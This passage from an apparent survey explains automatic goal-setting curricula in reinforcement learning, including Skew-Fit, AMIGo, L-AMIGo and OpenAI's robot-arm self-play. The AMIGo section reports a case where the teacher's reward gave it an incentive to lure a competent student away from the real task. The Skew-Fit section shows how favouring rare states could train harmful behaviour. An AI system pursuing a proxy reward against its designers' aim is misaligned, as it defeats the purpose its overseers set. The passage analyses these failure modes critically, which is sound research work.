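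Racanière and colleagues tested the system in two environments where most of the goals the setter could express were impossible. In the first, an agent moves around a simulated 3D room with furniture and coloured objects. Its goal is a colour, and it succeeds when the average colour at the centre of its view is close to that colour. If nothing in the room is green, it can carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the boundary between them. A harder version requires two particular colours side by side. The second environment, called alchemy, is a small grid with four two-coloured objects. The agent combines objects by picking them up one after another, without being able to put any down, and has to produce one similar to the goal object.

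"Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions" also tests which of the setter's three losses (validity, feasibility and coverage) are needed. When goals were single colours, several combinations of losses were enough. In the alchemy task, validity and coverage were both necessary, while feasibility only made the results more consistent. For colour pairs, removing any of the three made performance substantially worse. The setter's goals became much less varied over time without the coverage loss. When coverage was the only loss, the goals were extremely varied, but most were impossible or beyond the solver's current ability. Each condition had just three runs, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

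Racanière and colleagues also compared their method with Goal GAN. The two performed similarly when the agent only had to reach a location, although Goal GAN was less consistent. On the colour tasks, Goal GAN did worse and tended to propose goals that were too easy. The researchers suggest that its discriminator used most of its capacity to separate possible goals from impossible ones, leaving little for judging difficulty. This seems plausible, but they were testing their own version of a competing method, with a simplified replay list and with the GAN and the solver trained at the same time instead of in turn.

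### Limits of the generators

Racanière and colleagues also point out that nobody had tested Goal GAN in settings where the possible goals change between episodes. Its generator receives only random numbers as input, so it proposes goals from the same distribution regardless of the current layout. If the walls moved every episode, success in one maze would lead it to propose the same point in another maze, where that point might be inside a wall.

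To deal with this, Racanière and colleagues gave the setter and the judge an image of the current environment. They tested this in alchemy, where object colours change every episode, and in rooms recoloured each time with two random colours. The setter with the image trained better solvers than one without it, which in turn beat random goals. In alchemy, its solver did nearly as well as one trained on goals drawn from the true set of possible goals. But with more objects and colours, even this setter could not learn to produce feasible goals reliably. In the recoloured rooms, it did better when the researchers shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves little except the two main colours. They chose this simplification because they already knew what mattered in the task.

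The designers' choice of goal space is a more basic limit. The ant's goals are only positions, so the generator cannot propose goals such as standing on three legs, turning around or moving at a certain speed. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. Goal GAN generates only the description, which here is the two coordinates, while Florensa and colleagues wrote the function.

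Success tests can also allow the setter to settle on trivial goals. The three losses did not prevent this in alchemy, so Racanière and colleagues hand-wrote a rule withholding the reward whenever the agent failed to pick up an object.

A goal of intermediate difficulty is not necessarily useful. Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning to do flips, which would be difficult and novel but of little benefit. Goal GAN's labels depend only on success rates, so a harmful goal and a harmless one with the same rate would get the same label. If the designers know which tasks they want, a fourth loss in setter-solver can pull the setter's goals towards them. Racanière and colleagues tested this with pairs drawn from 12 particular colours. The solver learned nothing when trained on those pairs alone. It eventually learned the task with the ordinary setter, and did so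 much faster when the fourth loss was added. *All Life is Problem Creation* extends this idea with a setter that generates whole environments and aims to maximise the solver's improvement on a target task.

### What later methods changed

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the preference for intermediate difficulty but replaced the GAN. Their method, SVGG, learns two models. One predicts the solver's chance of reaching a goal. The other draws a boundary around the states reached so far, as an estimate of which goals are possible. The desired distribution of goals is proportional to the product of two terms:

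p_goals(g) ∝ p_skills(g) · p_valid(g)

The first term is high when the predicted chance of success is intermediate, and the second is high inside the boundary. SVGG represents this distribution with 100 candidate goals, called particles, and moves them in small steps. Each step pulls the particles towards suitable goals and pushes them apart so that they don't all gather in one place.

In four small mazes and two robot-arm tasks with added obstacles, SVGG reached a larger share of the possible goals than Goal GAN or MEGA, a method that favours rarely reached goals. It did about as well as its competitors in a U-shaped ant maze and a block-lifting task, where the goal space has fewer abrupt breaks. Goal GAN did worst overall and often proposed points outside the maze, although it had achieved 98% coverage in the branching maze of Florensa and colleagues. But the two studies used different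 mazes and different learning algorithms for the solver, and Castanet and colleagues labelled goals with a learned predictor instead of counting successes.

They also tested SVGG's criteria for good goals with a GAN generating the goals, and the results were very similar to Goal GAN's. This suggests that the problem came mainly from training a GAN on a constantly changing target, since the preference for intermediate difficulty worked well with particles.

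SVGG also adapts better when the environment changes. Castanet and colleagues added walls after the solvers had reached their best performance. Goal GAN and MEGA never matched the performance they reached when trained with those walls from the start, but SVGG did. When the solver appears to have mastered everything, SVGG's particles spread across the whole valid region. Some land where the new walls have made goals harder, and the solver's failures there correct the success predictor.

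Castanet and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised conditions. With m particles and d-dimensional goals, at least one particle eventually lands in any valid area whose diameter is at least √d / (m^(1/d) − 1) times that of the whole region. For 100 particles, this minimum is 16% of the region's diameter in two dimensions and 48% in three. It exceeds 100% in five or more dimensions, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. The experiments used two- or three-dimensional goals, and the researchers left image goals for future work.

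Other methods measure difficulty differently. *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) estimates it from imagined attempts in a learned model of the environment, so the robot doesn't have to make real attempts to find suitable goals. It selects goals where the policy's average closest approach just misses the success threshold.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) argues that a solver's immediate success rate is the wrong measure of difficulty if the solver will later face unfamiliar tasks. Its method, ULEE, gives the solver several episodes to explore and adapt, and counts only its success in the last few. A goal that the solver always misses at first but often reaches after practice can therefore count as intermediate. The designers still decide what part of a state counts as a goal. Pappalardo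 tested ULEE in grid worlds, where a goal was either the number of objects of each kind or the exact arrangement of the grid. He acknowledges that this choice affects which behaviours the system prioritises.

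## Skew-Fit: setting goals to cover every reachable state

Goal GAN and its successors choose goals by how often the solver reaches them, whereas *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) favors states the solver has rarely visited. The aim is a robot that can reach any state a user later asks for, so the setter should end up proposing every reachable state equally often. An open door should come up as a goal as often as a closed one, even if the robot has nearly always seen the door closed. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) argues for even coverage because it is the starting point with the smallest worst-case regret when the later goal is unknown.

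### Varied goals, reliably reached

The entropy of a random quantity, written H, measures how hard its value is to predict. It is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. The mutual information between two quantities, written I, is how much knowing one reduces the entropy of the other. It is the same whichever one is known, and zero when the two are independent.

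Let G be the goal that the setter proposes and S the state in which the episode ends. Pong and colleagues want S to vary widely over the whole of training, so H(S) should be high. They also want S to be predictable once someone has chosen a goal, so H(S | G), the entropy of S that remains when G is known, should be low. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mutual information, which also has a mirror-image form:

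H(S) − H(S | G) = I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

The left side is generally intractable to optimise directly, because the spread of final states depends on both the policy and the environment. The right side splits the objective between the setter, which raises H(G) by setting varied goals, and the solver, which lowers H(G | S) by learning to reach them. H(G | S) is the uncertainty that remains about the goal once we know the solver's final state. No uncertainty remains if the solver always reaches its goal.

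The mutual information between the goal and the final state depends on both the setter's choice of goals and the solver's behavior. Suppose the possible goals are four rooms and the setter picks each one equally often, so that H(G) is 2 bits. If the solver always reaches the right room, the mutual information is also 2 bits. If the solver ignores the goal and stays where it is, the mutual information is zero because its final room doesn't depend on the goal. It is also zero if the setter always picks the same room, however good the solver is.

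### Why the setter can't simply pick at random

If the designers could list the valid states, the setter could maximise H(G) by drawing from the list at random. They can't do this in most of Pong and colleagues' experiments, because each goal is a 48-by-48-pixel camera image. Almost all possible images are meaningless static, and nobody knows in advance which ones the robot could really see. The setter therefore has to work from states the solver has already visited, and early in training most of those are close to the start.

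Skew-Fit corrects this imbalance gradually. Its setter is a generative model, q, which Pong and colleagues implement as a variational autoencoder (VAE). This is a neural network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild it. It can produce new images and also estimate how common a given image is. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver attempts goals drawn from q, and the program stores the states it visits.
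2. The program gives each stored state s a weight of q(s)^α, where α is between −1 and 0. The rarer q estimates a state to be, the larger its weight.
3. The program draws a new sample from the stored states in proportion to these weights.
4. It trains the next version of q on that sample.

If p(s) is the share of visits that went to state s, that state's share of the new sample is proportional to p(s)·q(s)^α. The table gives the new shares for three states, assuming q estimates p exactly.

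| State | Share of visits | New share, α = −0.5 | New share, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 52% | 33% |
| B | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 33% |

With α = −0.5, each new share is proportional to the square root of the old one. The square roots are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, and dividing each by their total of 1.600 gives the third column. If the solver then visits the states in these proportions, a second round changes the shares to about 43%, 31% and 26%. With α = 0, the shares stay the same.

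Setting α to −1 evens out the shares in a single round, but only if q is accurate. Suppose q wrongly put A at 10% and C at 70%. A's share would then rise from 70% to 86%. Values closer to 0 even out the shares more slowly but do less damage when q is wrong. Because q is least reliable early on, Pong and colleagues first train it without the weights, for 5,000 steps in the image tasks.

The setter can also draw goals directly from the reweighted sample instead of from the generator, in which case it needs q only to calculate the weights. Pong and colleagues did this in most of their experiments and report that both versions work well.

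Skew-Fit trains the solver with an earlier method called reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG). The reward is minus the distance between the compressed versions of the current image and the goal image. Unlike the sparse rewards in Goal GAN, this gives the solver credit for getting closer.

### When the goals become uniform

Pong and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the setter's goals converge to a uniform distribution over all valid states. In their proof, each round raises the entropy of the sample unless the sample is already uniform. Entropy has a maximum, so it must level off, and it can't do so below the maximum because another round would raise it again.

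When q matches the solver's visits exactly, this works for any α with −1 ≤ α < 0. When q is only approximate, some range of α just below 0 still raises the entropy, provided that the logarithms of q and p are positively correlated. This roughly means that states with low probability under q also tend to have low probability under p. The range may change from round to round, so in this case one fixed α is not guaranteed to work throughout training.

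The proof also assumes a bounded set of valid states, unlimited samples, and a solver and generator that respond smoothly to small changes. It further assumes that the solver has some chance of ending in every valid state and that its final states are at least as varied as its goals. The last assumption rules out a solver that ignores its goals, so the theorem is about the setter and does not show that the solver will learn.

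Pong and colleagues point out that occasional random actions can give the solver a chance of reaching every state if it can get from any state to any other. This condition fails for a robot that can permanently break itself.

### From four rooms to a real door

The first experiment tests the goal setter alone by giving the agent an almost perfect goal-reaching policy in an environment of four connected rooms. Random noise shifts the agent's final position slightly, but not enough to carry it into another room, so it explores only if the setter proposes goals farther and farther away. When the setter samples goals uniformly from past experience, most stay near the start. With Skew-Fit, they quickly spread almost uniformly over all four rooms.

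Next, Pong and colleagues trained a simulated ant to reach positions in a labyrinth. They compared Skew-Fit with hindsight relabelling (HER), their own version of Goal GAN, and the goal-choosing part of DISCERN, a method that picks goals by clustering. They also tested a version of HER that favours unlikely goals and a method that gives a bonus for new states. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The earlier goal-choosing methods mostly set goals near the start, and the bonus for new states overwhelmed the reward for reaching the goal.

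This result is striking, but it has two weaknesses. First, Goal GAN had done well in the ant maze in its original paper. Here it had a different maze, a different learning algorithm for the solver and a reward based on distance, so its failure may not be entirely due to how it chooses goals. Second, Pong and colleagues set α to −2.5 for the ant, well outside the range their proof covers, so the proof does not support Skew-Fit's success there. In the three-state example, that value would give A 4% of the new sample, B 25% and C 71%, which is less even than the original shares, though an approximate q may soften this effect.

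In the three simulated image tasks, a robot arm had to open a door, push a puck or pick up an object. The solver trained only on images, with no task reward. Pong and colleagues tested it on goal images drawn evenly from the valid states and measured how far the door, puck or object ended up from its target. Skew-Fit did significantly better than RIG on its own, the full version of DISCERN and the methods from the ant experiment. Without Skew-Fit, RIG's goals nearly always showed the door closed, and often showed the puck in its starting position.

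RIG originally pretrained its VAE on images drawn evenly from all valid states. Pong and colleagues removed this step because Skew-Fit has no access to such images. This made the comparison fair but left the baseline weaker than the published method. Their test of different α values is clearer evidence that the weighting helps, since it changes nothing else. In the puck task, turning the weighting on halved the final distance to the target.

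In the pickup task, the arm lifted the object more and more often as training with Skew-Fit went on, while the rate stayed nearly constant with many of the other methods. After the first few lifts, images of the object in the air were rare in the stored data, so the setter proposed them more often and the solver got more practice at lifting.

The final experiment used a real robot arm and a small door on a table. Nobody gave the robot goals or rewards during practice, and nobody reset the arm or door between attempts. After every seven and a half minutes of practice, the researchers tested it on five goal images and judged by eye whether the door had reached the right angle. With Skew-Fit, the robot opened the door occasionally after three hours and succeeded almost every time after about five and a half. With RIG alone, it began to open the door only after five hours.

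Pong and colleagues report a final success rate of 95%. A single test on five goals can't produce that figure, so it must combine several tests. They also describe training only one robot policy with each method, so the exact size of the speed-up is uncertain. Still, it is impressive that a robot learned to open a real door from images without anyone telling it that opening doors was the task.

### Rare states can be harmful ones

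The reweighting that gave the arm more practice at lifting would also give it more practice at reaching states it first reached by accident. Suppose state C in the table is one where the arm has wedged its gripper behind the door. This state accounts for 10% of visits, but after reweighting it accounts for 20% of the goals with α = −0.5 and a third of them with α = −1. The solver then earns reward for wedging its gripper and gets better at it. Pong and colleagues did not test such a case, but this result follows directly from the weights.

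Unlike Alice, whose reward favoured traps, Skew-Fit's goal setter is not rewarded when the solver fails. But the weight q(s)^α depends only on how common a state is, and neither term of the mutual information measures harm. A rare state therefore gets more practice even if it is damaging, unless the designers exclude it.

This effect has limits. If the setter draws goals from stored states, an accident has to happen once before it can become a goal. The extra weight also shrinks as a state becomes more common, so in the ideal case a harmful state ends up with the same share as any other. Equal shares could still add up to a lot of harm if many states are harmful. A legged robot, for example, can lie on the ground in a great many positions, so if the setter covered them all evenly, the robot might spend much of its training falling over.

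In the real-door experiment, the physical set-up left few harmful states for the robot to reach. The arm worked within a 10-centimetre cube, its controller limited the size of each movement, and the door opened no more than 45 degrees.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) makes use of the tendency of coverage methods to reach bad states. It describes pretraining a policy with State-Marginal Matching, which tries to match a chosen distribution of states, and then collecting the behaviours that broke the safety constraints as training examples for a safer system. The researchers started the policy from random states, which probably made violations easier to find.

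### Do later methods add safety limits?

Limiting exploration for safety is an older idea than Skew-Fit. In the grid worlds of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an explorer under a strict safety constraint stayed out of a risky area even though the bonus for exploring was much higher there. But *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) describes earlier research on maximising entropy as almost exclusively unconstrained. For example, the objective in *SEMDICE* (2025) is only the entropy of the visited states.

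Wolf and colleagues add the missing constraint. Their method has no separate goal setter. It trains one policy to spread its visits as evenly as possible and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of any violation. In a grid world, the policy's entropy was only slightly below that of an unconstrained explorer. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training, the method kept violations within a tolerance of 0.01 at 92% of checkpoints, compared with 51% for an earlier method. These results suggest that a policy can explore safely without losing much coverage, at least in a small world where the designers have already given each state a danger score. But the constraint limits only the average score, so it may still allow occasional visits to a dangerous state.

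In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) draw goals uniformly from a range the designers chose. They first train a safety policy in simulation, where crashes do no damage. They then train a second policy to reach goals, and the safety policy takes over whenever the estimated risk is too high.

They tested this on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a standard method with no protection, partly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the edge of the track. The worst run had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and some runs had none. The drone covered nearly as many goals as with the standard method, with at most seven mistakes.

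The results depended heavily on the safety policy. With one version, the cart made no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst version led to more than 25. With lower risk thresholds, the cart made no mistakes but reached very few goals.

The closest match to Skew-Fit is URSA (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition). Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) tested it on a real four-legged robot in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*. URSA's targets are skills, meaning average features of the robot's movement, such as how much it uses each leg. URSA stores up to 4,096 skills and samples new targets around them. If the store is full when a new skill arrives, URSA removes whichever skill is most similar to another, so the collection becomes increasingly varied. Like Skew-Fit, URSA is designed to make the distribution of targets as even as possible.

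Unlike Skew-Fit, URSA has two protections that keep a fall from becoming a target just because it is rare. The designers define a set of safe states, such as those where the robot is upright, and URSA never adds a skill from outside that set. It also trains the policy to keep a predicted safety cost at or below zero.

Neither protection is complete. The first works only after the robot has been in the unsafe state. The second adds up costs over time, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues criticise such constraints because safe moments can cancel out unsafe ones. This could happen in URSA if its designers gave safe states a negative cost. The safe set also depends on how well the designers list the dangers, and Grillotti and colleagues leave it to future work to learn the safety limits from data.

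Other researchers use human judgement to steer skill discovery, in which a robot learns varied behaviours without a task. Yang and Moerland (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, describe a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in all directions because this made its skills more varied. They use a large pretrained model to score states according to what people want, then use the scores to weight the rewards for variety. With this change, the cheetah stopped rolling and avoided hazardous areas. *COLLIE* (2026) uses a small number of human labels for a similar purpose.

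Bastankhah and colleagues tried a more direct intervention on a solver with one fixed goal. They altered its learned representation so that every state in one room looked like the opposite of the goal. The solver avoided that room during and after training, and found other routes. The researchers call this experiment preliminary and had to choose the room themselves.

These methods can also steer a system towards harm. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses human preferences to guide what a robot learns. It reports that making one parameter negative can produce skills that go against human values, and recommends always keeping it positive.

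## AMIGo: a teacher paid when the student succeeds slowly

Skew-Fit models its goals on states the solver has already visited. *Learning with AMIGO* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) lets the setter choose any square on a map and rewards it according to how long the solver takes. It calls the setter the teacher and the solver the student. AMIGo stands for Adversarially Motivated Intrinsic Goals, but the two are only partly adversaries. The student earns more by being quick, and the teacher earns more when the student is slow. However, the teacher is penalized if the student fails, whereas Alice earned most when Bob failed.

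### Naming a tile

Campero and colleagues worked in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with walls, doors, keys, balls and chests. MiniGrid generates a new layout for every episode, and Goal GAN would fail here because its generator does not receive the layout as input. AMIGo's teacher is a neural network that takes the whole grid as input and outputs the coordinates of one tile. The student receives the same grid with that tile marked. The student succeeds if the tile's contents differ from those at the start of the episode, and the teacher then outputs another tile.

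The teacher never moves around the grid, so AMIGo doesn't need Alice's extra practice episodes or an environment that can be reset or reversed. But the teacher can propose impossible goals, because AMIGo has no validity rule to exclude them. It learns to avoid walls only because proposing them lowers its reward.

The student succeeds if it changes the target tile in any way, whether by standing on it, taking a key from it, opening a door on it or dropping a ball there. Campero and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one pair of coordinates can call for many different skills. They add that in other environments the easiest way to change a tile might be to throw something at it. But the test doesn't distinguish changes the designers would want from changes they wouldn't. If a tile held a vase, moving the vase and smashing it would both count. MiniGrid contains nothing worth protecting,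 so the experiments don't show how often a student would find a harmful shortcut.

### The teacher's reward

The teacher's reward depends on t⁺, the number of steps the student takes to change the tile, and on a threshold, t\*:

r_T = +0.7 if t⁺ ≥ t\*

r_T = −0.3 if t⁺ < t\*, or if the student never changes the tile

Campero and colleagues chose 0.7 and 0.3 by testing several values. If p is the probability that the student succeeds slowly, meaning in at least t\* steps, the teacher's expected reward is

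0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

The table applies this to four invented goals with t\* set to 7.

| Tile | What the student does | p | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the student | Always changes it in 2 steps | 0 | −0.30 |
| Inside a wall | Never changes it | 0 | −0.30 |
| Behind a locked door | Changes it slowly one time in three, otherwise fails | 0.33 | +0.03 |
| At the far end of the next room | Changes it slowly nine times in ten, otherwise fails | 0.90 | +0.60 |

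The break-even point is p = 0.3, so a goal on which the student fails two times in three still gives the teacher a slightly positive expected reward. But the teacher has to choose some tile, so it maximizes its expected reward by choosing the one with the highest p. The ideal goal for the teacher is one that the student reaches slowly every time. Goal GAN measures difficulty by success rate, so it would exclude that goal as too easy.

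The number of steps a student takes is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since even an expert needs many steps to reach a distant corner. With a fixed threshold t\*, the teacher could keep receiving a reward of 0.7 for proposing distant tiles from which the student no longer learned anything. AMIGo therefore raises t\* by one whenever the student succeeds in more than t\* steps ten times in a row. In early experiments, a fixed threshold also led to harder goals, but the researchers had to choose it carefully for each environment.

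The teacher also gets a bonus for naming a tile whose contents change from one episode to the next, such as a door that becomes a wall in the new layout. Another term in its training objective encourages it to vary its choices.

### One run on the hardest task

In OMhard, the hardest of the six test tasks, the student usually has to open a door, find a key of the right colour in a chest, unlock another door with it and reach a ball. Campero and colleagues show the goals that the teacher proposed in one run. It first proposed tiles close to the student, then tiles that the student could reach only by crossing rooms and opening doors, and finally tiles that required the student to remove obstacles or handle objects. Across their runs, goals of this last kind often appeared before the student had earned any reward from the external task.

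Once the student could reach nearby tiles quickly, the teacher's reward dropped until the teacher found harder goals. This happened again later in training, when the student became too good at those goals.

### Results in MiniGrid

Campero and colleagues ran 114 experiments across the six tasks, each repeated five times with different random seeds. The table shows the average reward from the external task at the end of training. A student that completes the task earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on its speed. RND (Random Network Distillation) gives a bonus for unfamiliar states, and RIDE for actions that change the state a lot. The ± figures, shown for the three hard tasks, are standard deviations across seeds.

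| Task | AMIGo | RND | RIDE | Asymmetric self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCmedium | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0 |
| OMmedium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| OMmedhard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0 |
| KChard | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.23 ± 0.40 | 0.19 ± 0.37 | 0 |
| KCharder | 0.44 ± 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OMhard | 0.17 ± 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo was about level with RND and RIDE on the easier tasks, and it was the only method to get any reward on the last two. But the averages for the hard tasks are misleading because runs tended either to succeed or to fail completely. On OMhard, only one run in five learned the task; one score of 0.85 and four zeros would give the 0.17 ± 0.34 in the table. With five seeds and spreads this large, AMIGo's lead on KChard could easily be due to chance.

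Campero and colleagues ran asymmetric self-play with the original researchers' code and checked that it could learn in easier MiniGrid environments. But they ran only the reverse version, and Bob may not be able to undo steps such as unlocking a door or emptying a chest. We can therefore infer little from its zeros about how the repeat version would have done.

An appendix compares the full system with five altered versions. The figures are the millions of steps each version took to reach its final level of reward, and "never" means it did not learn to earn any reward from the external task.

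| Version | KCmedium | OMmedium | OMmedhard | KChard | KCharder | OMhard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMIGo | 7 | 8 | 320 | 140 | 300 | 370 |
| No external reward for the teacher | 240 | 50 | never | never | never | never |
| No bonus for tiles that change between episodes | 400 | 37 | never | never | never | never |
| Added bonus for novel goals | 15 | 20 | 350 | 100 | 370 | never |
| Teacher's reward follows a bell curve around t\* | 320 | 60 | never | never | never | never |
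| Teacher's reward rises to t\*, then decays | never | never | never | never | never | never |

Removing either of two seemingly minor terms left AMIGo unable to learn the four harder tasks. Smoother rewards for the teacher also did worse than the abrupt threshold. Campero and colleagues report that these rewards often led the system down "rabbit holes", where the teacher settled on goals that did not help with the external task.

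The formula for the version in the last row suggests how this could happen. Below the threshold, the teacher receives t⁺/t\*, so when t\* is 7, a goal that always takes 6 steps gives it a reward of 0.86 out of 1. But t\* rises only after successes that take more than t\* steps, so a teacher that stays just below the threshold can get nearly the full reward indefinitely without proposing harder goals.

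### When the teacher's reward works against the task

The full system gives the teacher the environment's reward whenever the student completes the external task, regardless of which tile the teacher proposed. Without this reward, a competent student would be a problem for the teacher.

Suppose t\* is 30 and the student has learned to fetch the ball in 20 steps, which ends the episode. If the teacher names the ball's tile, the student gets there too quickly and the teacher loses 0.3. If the teacher names another tile and the student fetches the ball first, the episode ends before that tile changes, and the teacher again loses 0.3. The teacher gets 0.7 only if it names a tile that keeps the student away from the ball for at least 30 steps. As the student gets better at the intended task, the teacher therefore has more reason to draw it away. Campero and colleagues call this a degenerate case,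 and they added the teacher's reward for task completion to avoid it.

This is a small, documented case in which a teacher's incentive diverged from its designers' aim. Setting challenging but achievable goals had seemed a good proxy for preparing the student, but it stopped being one once the student was good at the task.

The ablation shows that giving the teacher external reward matters, but not exactly why. On the four harder tasks, the version without it never learned to earn any external reward, so its student never became competent enough for the teacher's goals to draw it away from the task. Rewarding the teacher this way may also have helped earlier in training, by steering it towards useful tiles after the student's first lucky successes. The remedy works only if the designers have a reward that expresses what they want. Campero and colleagues also propose AMIGo for environments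 that provide no reward, where this remedy is unavailable.

### L-AMIGo: goals in words

Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, replaced the coordinates with short descriptions such as "open the red door". In their version, L-AMIGo, a program in the environment produces a message when something describable happens, and the student succeeds when the message matches its goal. The teacher starts with no goals and adds each message to its list when the student first triggers it. The thresholds and rewards work as before.

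Some messages describe goals that are impossible in certain layouts. For example, a grid may have no red door. L-AMIGo's teacher therefore multiplies its learned preference for a goal by a learned estimate of how likely the goal is to be achievable in the current layout. Removing the estimate made little difference on average, but training in MiniGrid became much less stable.

Mu and colleagues compared L-AMIGo with AMIGo on 13 tasks, with five runs of each. Six tasks came from MiniGrid and seven from MiniHack, a set of challenges built in the dungeon game NetHack. They report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. L-AMIGo scored 0.84 overall and AMIGo 0.57, an improvement of 47%. In one MiniHack task, a minotaur chases the student, which has to find a magic wand and use it to kill the minotaur. AMIGo's goals are coordinates, which are a poor way to specify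 an action like using a wand. AMIGo scored 0 on this task and L-AMIGo scored 0.85, although L-AMIGo's 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.90.

Some of the overall gain came from giving L-AMIGo information that AMIGo lacked. When Mu and colleagues let every MiniGrid student read the messages, even when the messages weren't used as goals, the overall gain fell to 23%.

They also replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so "go to the red door" no longer had anything in common with "go to the blue door". L-AMIGo's score was 0.20 higher with the real words. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps mainly by grouping many states under one description, and that the meaning of the words matters less. That conclusion fits the other method they tested, which did about as well with numbers, better than it fits L-AMIGo, which lost most of its 0.27 advantage over AMIGo.

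Stating goals in words makes the curriculum easy to read. In KChard, the teacher first proposed opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key and putting it in various places, and finally picking up the ball, which was the external task. In the minotaur task, the teacher proposed useless goals for a while, such as throwing stones at the minotaur, before it proposed goals involving the wand.

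Only 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages are relevant to a typical MiniGrid task. When Mu and colleagues gave a student a fixed reward for every message, it got stuck on easy ones, such as running into the nearest wall, and did worse than with no extra reward. A rising difficulty threshold prevents this, but it doesn't filter out undesirable goals. Mu and colleagues advise caution where the language describes harmful behaviour.

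Their new runs of the original AMIGo also show how much its scores depend on experimental details. It scored 0.92 on KCharder, up from an earlier average of 0.44, but only 0.18 on OMmedium, down from 0.92. The two papers average their scores differently, and in the later runs the student could see only a small area around itself.

### Later teachers, and methods without one

AMIGo no longer has the best results on these tasks. In the runs by Mu and colleagues, NovelD, which rewards moving from familiar to unfamiliar states and has no teacher, scored 0.91 on OMhard against AMIGo's 0.17. But NovelD scored 0 on KCharder, so neither method was better on every task. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) reports that another exploration bonus came close to the best possible score within 70 million steps on ObstructedMaze-Full, the hardest maze of this type that it tested.

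*Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) replaces the learned teacher with a pretrained language model. The model receives the full MiniGrid layout and breaks the task into steps, such as fetching the key and then opening the door. The paper reports that students needed up to 200 times fewer training steps than with AMIGo or L-AMIGo. This teacher has no reward of its own that could favor goals that lead the student away from the task.

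The model also had much more help than AMIGo's teacher. Its prompt specified that the ball was the final goal and that keys open locked doors. To avoid querying the model in every episode, Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues measured how often its suggestions differed from the correct steps, then trained students on correct steps with errors added at a similar rate. For these runs, the method seems to require knowing the correct steps for each layout, which AMIGo's teacher did not have.

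Language models can do more than choose goals. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), a model proposes the goals and supplies the success test, which makes the range of possible goals "virtually unbounded". More recent work often limits the model more tightly. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that designers often restrict the model to a set of valid instructions that the agent can carry out. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the survival game Craftax, the researchers supply every goal and its success condition, and the model reasons about the curriculum. *MAGELLAN* (2025) uses learning progress, the earlier criterion from SAGG-RIAC, and predicts it across large sets of goals expressed in language.

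A pretrained model may still be a poor judge of which goals are worth practising. Molinaro, August and colleagues gave five models a text version of a game that 175 people had played (*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, 2026). In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions to brew and guessed its recipe. Nobody had to learn all the recipes, but people gradually explored and differed widely in their choices. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as the human participants would, helped only a little.

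If a model chose goals for a student in the same way, the curriculum could become as narrow as Alice's did in the swimmer experiment. But the models in this study chose goals for themselves, and unlike Campero and colleagues' AMIGo teacher, they were not trained on a student's results.

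## OpenAI's robot-arm self-play: goals with a demonstration attached (2021)

AMIGo's teacher can propose a tile inside a wall as a goal, because it doesn't have to reach the goal itself. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, OpenAI's robotics team returned to the 2017 method, in which Alice sets a goal by reaching it first. Alice and Bob each control a simulated robot arm at a table of objects, and a goal is a position and orientation for every object. The team wanted one policy that could arrange the objects in any way a person asked. Bob trained only on Alice's goals, whereas in 2017 self-play had supplemented training on an external task.

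### The five-goal game

Alice and Bob work in separate copies of the same scene. Alice has 100 steps to move objects in the version with one or two blocks, and 250 in a larger version with up to ten objects. Her final layout becomes the goal. If no object has moved or any object is off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends. Otherwise Bob tries to reproduce the layout in his copy. He succeeds when every object is within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target.

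Alice then sets another goal, up to five in total. Later goals can build on earlier ones, for example by adding a third block to a stack of two. Once Bob fails, he gets no more turns in that episode, but Alice keeps setting goals, and the program counts these remaining goals as failures.

For each goal, Alice earns 1 point if it is valid and 5 more if Bob fails. She loses 3 if any object lies outside the placement area, which is the space the gripper can reach and the camera can see. Bob earns 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses that point if he later knocks the object away, and earns 5 when everything is in place. The table shows the scores for an invented episode with two blocks.

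| Goal | What Alice does | What Bob does | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
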